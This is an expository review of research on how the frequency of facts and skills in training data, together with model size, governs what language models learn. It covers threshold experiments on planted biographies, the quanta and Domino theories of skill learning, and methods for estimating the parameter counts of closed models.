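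What a model already knows may be a better predictor. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to match 800 medical terms with their codes in a standard reference list. "Ataxia", for example, has the code HP:0001251. Before this training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and recorded whether any was correct. A correct answer would mean that the model had at least a weak memory of the code.

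Each pass through the data contained five differently worded prompts for each term. The model took an average of 2.9 passes (roughly 15 exposures) to learn the codes it weakly remembered and 11.4 passes (roughly 57 exposures) to learn the others. The second average is an underestimate because the model never learned 30% of the codes in that group.

The number of times a code appeared in medical articles predicted how fast the model learned it, but the number of times the corresponding term appeared did not. This makes sense because articles often mention ataxia without giving its code, while an article that prints the code probably also names the condition. The number of diseases linked to a term in a reference database was also a strong predictor. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi describe the model's existing knowledge as the strongest predictor, but it is hard to compare with the database count because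 existing knowledge was measured only as yes or no.

Training on new facts can also erase old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished models on new people, knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Exposures early in training may therefore have little lasting effect unless later text repeats the fact.

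### Whether a fixed number exists

No single number of exposures is enough for every fact, and the number needed can vary even for the same kind of text in the same model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite emails and planted test strings in the training data. In some runs, different strings appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times, and in others every string appeared equally often. The same number of repetitions could leave a detectable trace in the mixed runs but none when every string was repeated that many times.

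*What the Loss Curve Misses* reports that models needed more exposures per fact when they trained with 4-bit numbers, which save computation, than with the usual 16-bit ones. For most of the training run on natural text, the lower precision hurt recall most for facts with 64 to 128 exposures. At the end, it hurt recall most for facts with about 32.

Estimates range from one exposure, for a random sequence in a model that has had a lot of practice, to hundreds or more, depending on the setting. In other experiments, models failed to learn invented biographies even after thousands of exposures. For small models trained on natural text, 10 to 100 exposures is a reasonable first guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for a different model or kind of fact.

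A forecaster can still estimate how many exposures a fact needs in a particular case by adding invented facts to the intended training mix at several frequencies and recording when the model learns them. Their wording should vary as much as that of real facts, and the test should use the same kind of question as the forecast. The resulting curve would show the probability that the model has learned a fact at each frequency, but only for that model size and training method.

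## How the frequency a fact needs falls as models grow

A larger model can learn rarer facts partly because it can store more facts. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, so a birth city drawn from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on invented biographies and found that, with enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Li (a different Li) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata in 100 passes would take about a trillion parameters.

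If a corpus contained only facts, all equally common, the number a model could learn would grow in proportion to the model's size. But most of a pretraining corpus is other text, and predicting that text uses the same parameters. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tests how well models learn facts when the training data mixes them with other text.

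### Biographies mixed into web text

The researchers gave each invented person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, and each sentence was worded using one of five templates. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The researchers tested each model by having it complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact answers as correct.

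A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 1.28 million people, learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters and biographies of 320,000 people improved less abruptly. Its accuracy was still near chance when biographies made up 25% of the text, then rose to 7% when they made up 30%, 40% when they made up 40%, and 58% when they made up 45%.

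Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fixed the share and increased the model size. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so the strict scoring can't fully explain the pattern. They found a similar jump in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though they trained those on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively.

The small model had enough capacity to store all the facts. The five attributes of one person contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 people require about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model can hold about 140 million bits.

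When the 410-million-parameter model began to learn, each person appeared only two or three times per billion tokens, because a biography is about 100 tokens long and there were a great many people. Real facts therefore don't need to fill a third of a corpus to be learned.

### Why share can matter more than count

Three of the runs with the 70-million-parameter model gave every person the same number of exposures but diluted them with different amounts of web text. A fourth run was much longer:

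| Biographies as a share of the text | Total training tokens | Exposures to each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

Guessing gives 0.4%. In the first three rows, the exposure count is the same, so the share determines the result. In the last row, the model gets more than seven times as many exposures to each person as in the first and still learns almost nothing, so a forecast based on exposure count alone would be badly wrong.

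Diluting the biographies a little only slowed learning. Between biography shares of 80% and 40%, the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy grew linearly with 1/share. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice the steps predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the biographies at 20% of the training text but raised each person's frequency by randomly deleting people from the set of 1.28 million. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4% with everyone included, 1.2% with 800,000 people and 39.8% with 720,000. Each person appeared only 11% more often in the set of 720,000 than in the set of 800,000. This is strong evidence for a threshold, because the type of fact, the model size and the amount of web text were all the same.

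Chang and colleagues had also suggested that a fact needs a minimum frequency because a model forgets it between exposures. In their experiments, models forgot much faster when each training step contained less text. Gu and colleagues varied the text per step by a factor of four and found little effect on accuracy, so in their setting accuracy depended on how often a person came up per token.

### Deriving the threshold

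To explain these results, Gu and colleagues describe an ideal learner that reaches the lowest average loss its capacity allows. It fills its capacity with whatever reduces the loss most per bit. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. Suppose a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of all predictions. Storing one bit of the answer saves one bit of loss each time, so it lowers the average loss by *f*.
2. Let *W*(*M*) be the lowest loss on web text that a model with capacity *M* can reach. Spending one more bit on web text lowers this loss by −*W*′(*M*), the steepness of the curve at that point.
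3. Storing the fact is therefore worthwhile only if *f* is greater than −*W*′(*M*). (Strictly, one multiplies the second quantity by web text's share of the mix, which is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of it.)
4. If the loss on web text follows a power law, *W*(*M*) = *C* + *A* × *M*^−α, then −*W*′(*M*) = α*A* × *M*^−(α+1).

Since capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, this gives a law for the threshold frequency:

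threshold frequency ∝ (number of parameters)^−(α+1)

The extra 1 in the exponent α + 1 makes a large difference. With α = 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues measured for FineWeb-Edu, doubling the model's size removes only 18% of the web loss that remains above *C*, but it cuts the benefit of one more bit used for web text by 59%. The larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so the patterns that remain compete less with rare facts. The same exponent also appears in the quanta theory of Michaud and colleagues, which applies it to the frequencies of skills.

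The theory also explains why longer training helped so little. Longer training increases how many times the model sees a fact but leaves the fact's frequency *f* unchanged, so it doesn't make the fact worth storing. Because every person in the experiment was equally common, the facts about them all became worth storing at about the same point.

The measured jump was less sharp than the theory implies, at least for the smaller model. If the 70-million-parameter model stores 2 bits per parameter, it should go from learning none of the biographies to learning all of them when the ratio of biographies to web text rises by about 15%. In the experiment, this ratio more than doubled between the 25% and 45% mixes, but accuracy at 45% was still only 58%. This may be partly because the theory describes a fully trained model, and 32 billion tokens may not have been enough to train this one fully.

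Zucchet and colleagues' work suggests an alternative to the capacity account. They found that models stay on a plateau, recalling nothing about individuals, until they have built a general mechanism for looking people up. A model stuck at chance on diluted biographies could lack this mechanism, even if storing the facts would be a good use of its capacity. One could test this by training a model on a high share of biographies until it learns them, then lowering the share below the threshold. The model should gradually lose the biographies if storing them is no longer a good use of capacity, but keep them if the difficulty was only in starting to learn them.

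### The measured exponent

To measure how the threshold changes with model size, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 groups, with frequencies that fell as a power of the group's rank. Biographies made up only 1% of the training text. For each model size, the researchers started from the most common group and took the first group with accuracy below 80% as the threshold.

On logarithmic scales, the thresholds fell along a roughly straight line with a slope of −1.152. This is fairly close to the predicted slope of −1.283, considering that the prediction used only the loss on web text, not the biographies.

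With the measured exponent, a fact ten times rarer needs 10^(1/1.152), or about 7.4 times as many parameters. The following table extends the calculation:

| How much rarer the fact is | Parameters needed, exponent 1.152 | Parameters needed, exponent 1.283 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.4 times as many | 6.0 times as many |
| 100 times | 54 times | 36 times |
| 1,000 times | 400 times | 220 times |

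The small difference between the exponents matters more as the gap in frequency grows, which is a problem for long-range forecasts based on the law.

A rough comparison of the earlier runs suggests an even lower exponent. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn when each person appeared about 8 times per billion tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model at a little under 3 times. The threshold fell about threefold for a model nearly six times as large, whereas an exponent of 1.152 predicts a nearly eightfold drop. The larger model was probably further from its limit, since it had seen each person only about a third as often by the end of the run. Still, the law may describe fully trained models better than models trained on a typical budget. The cost of training also kept the researchers from repeating all of their experiments with different random starting points.

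### The Wikipedia test

Gu and colleagues also looked for the law in finished models, using PopQA and the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subjects. For each model, they estimated a threshold popularity, the lowest number of page views above which the model got 60% of the questions right.

Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the frequency threshold generally fell in a straight line with model size on logarithmic scales, although the slope differed between families. A single line also fitted most of a larger set of 30 models and closely predicted the thresholds of OLMo models left out of the fit.

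This supports a power law but says little about its exponent, because page views are only a stand-in for how often the corpus states a fact. Li found that the name of a thing and its founding or opening year can differ widely in how well models know them:

| Language editions of Wikipedia that cover the thing | Names answered correctly | Years answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
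| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Each fact seems to need a high enough frequency of its own, however famous its subject. Text about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always includes its name but seldom the year it opened. The 60% in the PopQA test is also an average over everything above the threshold, including the most popular subjects, so the model may do much worse on facts right at the threshold.

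### A threshold for calculating slopes

The same study contains some of the most direct evidence that skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They trained models on a mix of this collection and ordinary web text, and tested them on 1,000 new problems.

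Accuracy stayed low and then rose quickly, both as the models grew and as the mathematical text made up more of the mix. The models can't have done this by memorising answers. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million problems. A typical run with 40% mathematical text covered fewer than 3.5 million of them, yet the model solved 60% of the test problems.

A second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers by comparing them one at a time, showed the same kind of threshold. There are 10^60 possible lists, yet a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples.

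Repeated exposure to a method can have the same all-or-nothing effect as repeated exposure to a fact. In both tasks, the relevant frequency is how often the method appears, since hardly any problem comes up twice. The researchers didn't measure how fast the threshold falls with model size for these tasks, so there is no exponent to compare with the one for biographies. The training examples were also much cleaner than natural text, where explanations of slopes vary in quality and are mixed with other topics.

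### Recalling scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula for existing models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked whether the references were real and how accurate their details were, and another model judged whether they were relevant. The quality score is the product of these two results, averaged over the references.

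For the main analysis, they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. The function σ is the logistic curve, or sigmoid, which levels off at 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.46 on one with 100,000.

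Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and size and topic frequency together explain 60%. Smith and colleagues also report 74–94% within individual families of models, but these figures are less impressive than they look because each comes from a straight line fitted to only three to six models, and a line will often pass close to three points by chance. The fits also seem to use each model's average quality, which removes the variation between topics. The comparable figure for all 16 models is 79%.

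The kinds of mistakes also changed with size. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled works that were more obscure. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This comparison is closer to a test of frequency than the one between topics, because a paper's citation count is a fair guide to how often other papers mention it.

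According to the formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs only about twice as many parameters for the same quality, far less than the factor of 7.4 from the biographies. The most likely reason is that *S* counts how many works exist, not how often people mention each one. The best-known papers in a field with ten times as many papers may be only slightly more famous. The two results would agree if the references that models tend to recall were about 2.3 times as frequent in a field ten times as large. That seems plausible, but nobody has checked it against a corpus.

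Another limitation is that Smith is one of the founders of the service that checked the references. When the other four researchers validated the service, it agreed with human judgements 94% of the time and never passed an invented reference as real. A more basic limitation is that the researchers couldn't vary a topic's frequency themselves, so the formula describes a correlation.

### Facts that interfere with each other

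Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A network with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more concepts than that, their directions have to overlap, and recalling one concept brings some interference from the others.

For two random directions in *N* dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√*N*, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.5% for 40,000. If the strength of a stored fact grows as a power *b* of its frequency, a model can recall the fact when

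*f*^*b* > 1/√*N*, or equivalently *f* > *N*^(−1/(2*b*))

This is again a threshold frequency that falls as a power of size, but the account doesn't predict how fast it falls, because neither *b* nor the relation between *N* and the number of parameters is known well enough. With suitable values, the account could match the exponent of Gu and colleagues or almost any other. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are merely consistent with the account and that they chose the sigmoid partly for convenience.

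In the capacity theory, the model never stores a rare fact, whereas in the superposition theory it stores the fact too weakly to retrieve it reliably. The superposition theory fits better with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that the largest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested but often fail to recall the less popular ones. The capacity theory seems more relevant to small models, which had failed to store most of those facts.

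### Sharp thresholds and smooth averages

Smith and colleagues found a gradual curve, while Gu and colleagues found a jump. Both can be right, because an average over facts with many frequencies will rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact suddenly.

Suppose a test contains 100 questions in each of five frequency bands, with each band ten times rarer than the last. If every fact has a sharp threshold and the exponent is 1.152, a model needs 7.4 times as many parameters to learn each further band, which adds 20 percentage points to its score. If the frequencies within the bands also vary evenly, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The line levels off at both ends, where the model knows none or all of the facts, so the full curve is roughly a sigmoid. The invented biographies in the main experiments all had the same frequency, so accuracy on them jumped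 instead of rising gradually.

Li uses a similar argument to explain why the overall score on his seven tiers of obscure questions rises in a straight line as models grow. Tenfold growth in parameters added 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest, so different tiers account for most of the improvement at different sizes. The test's design partly produces this pattern, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them.

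Facts with the same frequency also differ in how clearly the text states them and how easy they are to guess, which blurs the threshold even within a narrow frequency band. A smooth average therefore doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for individual facts, but it doesn't establish them either. The best evidence for them comes from the planted biographies.

### Estimating the size of a hidden model

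If recall depends so strongly on size, one can use the facts a model recalls to estimate its parameter count, which many developers don't disclose. In an early attempt, Gu and colleagues used their PopQA line to estimate that GPT-4o has 226 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 39 billion to 1.3 trillion.

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models on his obscure questions and used it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. To measure the error, he left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction from the estimate.

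An earlier version gave much larger figures, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 720 billion for GPT-4o. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenged these estimates and proposed changes to the questions and the scoring. The earlier version subtracted points for wrong answers, and Li now acknowledges that how it handled negative scores could inflate the largest estimates several times over. The revised version has no penalty and puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion. Li also removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, but this changed individual estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

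*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from its memory of popular texts rather than obscure facts. Nikolić took 37 texts that almost every large corpus should contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words, and asked for the next word. Larger models were right more often. He reduced each model's results to a single score and fitted a curve relating that score to size, using 19 open models that use all of their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

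Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token. For these, Nikolić offers only a lower bound on the total number of parameters. In the 16 open models he tested, the bound was between 11% and 86% of the true total. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts a mixture model's factual knowledge better than the number active at once, and Smith and colleagues also found a consistent trend using the total.

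The following table compares some estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Li, first version | Li, revised version | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1), with thinking | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) | 111 billion |

The last two columns don't contradict each other, since a lower bound can be well below the true size. But they leave a wide range of possible sizes, and there is no disclosed figure to check them against. Above a trillion parameters, Li's line is also based on only two open models.

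Nikolić criticises Li's method for relying on a language model to mark the answers and on penalties chosen to improve the fit. He notes that the first version estimated Claude Haiku 4.5 at less than half the size of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and attributes this to the newer model declining to answer more often. Even without the penalty, the newer model scores 7 points lower, which on Li's line corresponds to about a third of the predecessor's size. Nikolić's lower bound on size instead rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters.

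His method assumes that all the models saw the popular texts about equally often. To support this, he shows that the models largely agree on which of these texts are easiest to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts. But the models could also agree because some texts are more predictable than others, and a correlation based on only four texts is very noisy.

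These methods work because newer open models know about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size. Reasoning, however, has improved at a given size. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month for models of the same size. If better training methods keep reducing the model size that a skill requires, a threshold measured on one generation will be too high for the next, even if the skill is just as common in the training text.

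## The theory that skills are learned in order of use

The exponent α + 1 in the threshold law for facts also appears in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, which treats facts and skills alike. If the theory is right, how often predictions require a skill determines how large a model must be, and how much data it needs, to learn that skill.

### Quanta in a fixed order

The theory rests on three assumptions:

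1. What a model needs for predicting text divides into separate pieces of knowledge and skill, the quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order. Greater scale adds further quanta to the end of the list.
3. The frequency with which predictions use a quantum falls as a power of its rank.

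A poet's birthplace could be one quantum. Another could be a procedure for addition, which a model needs in order to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because there are too many such sums to memorise. The frequency of a quantum is the share of all predictions that it would improve. For the quantum of rank *k*, this share is

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all ranks, so that the shares add up to 1.

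In the simplest version, each prediction relies on at most one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

loss = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *n*^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The exponent changes from α + 1 to α because the loss depends on the total frequency of the quanta the model hasn't yet learned, and summing *k*^(−(α+1)) from rank *n* onwards gives about *n*^(−α)/α.

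### Parameters and data for a given rank

Suppose every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*. A model with *N* parameters then has room for *N*/*C* quanta, so the number it learns is proportional to *N*, and the loss above *a* falls as *N*^−α.

Suppose a model needs τ examples of each quantum to learn it. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*ₖ that use the quantum of rank *k*, so the model learns that quantum when *D* × *p*ₖ reaches τ. The amount of data required is τ/*p*ₖ, which grows as *k*^(α+1). The number of quanta learned therefore grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above *a* falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

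They estimated α + 1 for language models in two ways, which gave 1.24 and 1.083. The following table shows what each value would mean for a skill further down the list:

| How much lower the skill ranks | Parameters needed | Data needed, exponent 1.24 | Data needed, exponent 1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times as many | 17 times as much | 12 times as much |
| 100 times | 100 times | 300 times | 150 times |
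| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 5,200 times | 1,800 times |

A larger model also needs more computation for each training example. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) measures computation as parameters multiplied by training time. With an exponent of 1.24, a skill ten times further down the ranking would need about 170 times as much computation.

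A forecaster is more likely to have an estimate of a skill's frequency than of its rank. If frequency is proportional to rank^-1.24, a skill that is ten times rarer has a rank number 10^(1/1.24), or about 6.4, times as large. Under the theory, learning it would take about 6.4 times as many parameters and ten times as much data. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured for planted facts gives a similar figure of 7.4 times as many parameters for a fact that is ten times rarer.

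### Sudden gains and a smooth curve

As with facts, sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, because each one changes the average so little. With α equal to 0.24, the formulas give these values:

| Quanta learned | Predictions that still lack their quantum | Reduction from the last quantum learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 29% | 0.07 points |
| 1,000 | 17% | 0.004 points |
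| 10,000 | 10% | 0.0002 points |

The loss above *a* is proportional to the middle column. When a model learns its thousandth quantum, that loss falls by only about one part in four thousand, too little to notice on a graph. But on the few predictions that use the quantum, the loss drops from *b* to *a*.

A skill in the ordinary sense may depend on several quanta. Suppose one requires the quanta of ranks 2,000, 3,000 and 40,000. A model can't fully acquire the skill until it has learned 40,000 quanta, so the rarest quantum determines when the model acquires it. Michaud and colleagues use the same idea to explain why some benchmark scores rise gradually, because the relevant quanta are far apart in the list, while others jump, because the quanta are close together or there is only one.

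### A test with known skills

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew every skill and its frequency. The network receives a string of 600 ones and zeros. Exactly one of the first 500 digits is a one, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. In each subtask, the network must determine whether a particular set of three of the remaining 100 digits contains an odd or even number of ones, a property called parity. It has to learn from examples which three digits matter. Subtask frequencies fell as rank^−1.4, so α was 0.4.

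The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency, most frequent first. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately following a power law in network size, amount of data and training steps.

Some of the measured exponents differed from the theory's predictions. Learning time scaled as frequency^−0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as many steps, rather than the predicted ten times. As a result, the loss fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponent for network size also differed somewhat from α, perhaps because larger networks learn better as well as having more capacity.

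Nam and colleagues solved a simplified version of this task exactly. In their equations, the strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve:

strength of skill *k* = 1 / (1 + *c* × e^(−*r* × *p*ₖ × *T*))

*T* is the training time, and the constants *c* and *r* are the same for every skill. Frequency appears only as a multiplier of time, so a skill half as common as another follows the same curve at half the speed.

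Nam and colleagues trained a small network on a single skill to set one constant, then predicted when another network would learn each of five skills. The network began to learn the skills at about the predicted times but took longer than predicted to perfect them. They also predicted how much data the network would need, using an estimate of 800 examples per skill. Their predictions for network size were less reliable, because a network occasionally learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, learned parity skills at times proportional to *k*^(α+1), as the theory predicts.

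In the right conditions, researchers can therefore use a model's performance on one skill to forecast when it will learn another. But these conditions are very favourable, because the skills are independent and equally difficult, and the researchers set their frequencies. The results show that the mechanism can produce power laws, but not whether natural language has the same structure.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

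For language, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell as *N*^−0.083, where *N* is the number of these parameters. They left the largest model out of the fit because it didn't follow the same trend.

On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the sharp drops occur on tokens that depend on a single quantum, and the gradual declines on tokens that depend on many. This explanation is hard to refute, because any smooth curve could be the sum of many small jumps. They acknowledge that a continuous process might explain the gradual declines more simply, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

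The researchers compared gradients to find individual quanta. The gradient for a prediction describes how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that prediction most quickly. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest model had given a probability above 90%, calculated how similar the gradients were for every pair, and used a clustering program to group the tokens.

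Many of the groups made sense. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed. Most groups each contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. In a second model, trained on simple stories, one group contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later", and another contained the word "time" after "Once upon a".

If each group corresponds to a quantum, the group sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell as rank^−1.24. The loss curve's measured exponent of 0.083 implies a power-law exponent of 1 + 0.083, or 1.083. Michaud and colleagues estimate that the clustering exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so they consider the two figures compatible.

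The match is weaker than it looks because adding 1 to the loss exponent hides a large relative difference. Without the 1, the clusters give 0.24, nearly three times the 0.083 from the loss curve. Under the theory, a tenfold increase in parameters removes 42% of the loss above *a* if α is 0.24, but only 17% if α is 0.083.

The clustering method also gave the wrong answer on the parity task, where it estimated an exponent of about 1.1 and the true value was 1.4. If it underestimated the exponent for language by the same amount, the correct value would be about 1.5, even further from 1.083. The estimate of 1.24 is therefore only weak evidence for the theory.

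### Learning one task after another

Whether learning time is inversely proportional to frequency depends on how the training algorithm changes the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

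They attribute the effect to the way many training algorithms set the size of each parameter update. In ordinary gradient descent, a task that is ten times rarer contributes a tenth as much to each update. Widely used algorithms such as Adam rescale the updates, so a weak overall gradient can still produce large steps. An extreme version uses only the sign of the gradient for each parameter. Until the network learns the most common task, that task determines nearly all the signs. Its gradient then almost disappears, and the next most common task determines the signs instead.

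In the resulting Domino model, the network learns tasks strictly in order of frequency and spends the same time on each. The order is the same as in the quantization model, but the timing is different:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the skill of rank *k* | proportional to *k*^(α+1) | proportional to *k* |
| Loss exponent for parameters | α | α |
| Loss exponent for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
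| Steps for a skill ranked ten times lower, with α = 0.24 | 17 times as many | 10 times as many |

The published exponents don't settle which model is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, according to Liu and colleagues, and a later reanalysis gave 0.34 and 0.37. For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original data exponent is slightly closer to the quantization model's prediction, while the reanalysis is closer to the Domino model's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-task parity experiment with different settings of the Adam optimizer, the exponents from the best-performing settings tended to fall between the two predictions.

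An exponent of 0.34 for parameters would also imply that the frequencies of quanta fall as rank^−1.34. The exponent estimated from the clusters, 1.24, is between 1.34 and the 1.083 from the Pythia models, so it could appear to support the theory with either loss curve.

The Domino model assumes that each task is much more common than the next. Under a power law, this fails for neighbouring ranks. The quanta ranked 1,000 and 1,001 would have almost the same frequency, so a network would presumably learn them together. In a less strict model by Liu and colleagues, tasks compete for parameter updates but can progress at the same time. Learning time still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, provided little training effort is wasted.

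Liu and colleagues also studied tasks that interfere with one another, representing each task as a direction in parameter space. When these directions overlap, as in superposition, learning one task can help or harm another. In their simulations, some skills got worse before they improved, and others never improved. When task frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly (α = 0), the loss in this model fell as a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of about 0.34, whereas the quantization and Domino models both predict an exponent of zero.

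In the Domino model, a skill's rank matters more than its frequency for forecasting when it will be learned. To estimate the training time, a forecaster would need to know how many other skills are more common, as well as how often predictions use the skill.

### Common skills as prerequisites

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, which Michaud and colleagues list as one of its limitations. For instance, a model that can already multiply and subtract can presumably learn long division more easily. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built this kind of dependence into the parity task, using four simple subtasks that each asked for the parity of four digits and a composite task that asked for the parity of all sixteen.

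Of 40 networks trained on equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, again for 2 billion examples, and none learned it. The composite task made up a fifth of the examples in the first experiment and all of them in the second, so it was five times as frequent in the experiment where no network learned it.

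The result on the composite parity task is a clear counterexample to the idea that a skill's own frequency determines when a network learns it. The researchers suggest that the networks first learned to compute the four simple parities and then combined the results, which is much easier than discovering sixteen relevant digits at once. Networks with a second hidden layer, which can hold the combining step, learned the composite task faster and more reliably than networks with only one hidden layer. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and say it isn't clear whether real skills depend on one another so strongly.

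*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) makes dependence a formal rule, under which a model acquires a skill only after it has acquired all of that skill's prerequisites. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, released in September 2026, combine prerequisites with frequency in one formula:

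learning time ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand is the share of examples that require a computation, even if only as one step. Conditional complexity is how hard the computation is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, *x*⁸ may be hard to learn directly but easy for a network that has learned to square numbers, since it only has to square three times.

In a test with 64 parity tasks of equal complexity and no prerequisites, the network learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as the typical drop for a single task. In another test, each task had two components, and the loss on one task paused at an intermediate level after the network had learned only one component.

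Minniti and colleagues also varied how often composite ("child") tasks appeared in training relative to the simpler "parent" tasks they were built from. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as common, networks learned the parent tasks first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by finding direct shortcuts. Whether a network has to learn one skill before another can therefore depend on how often each appears in training.

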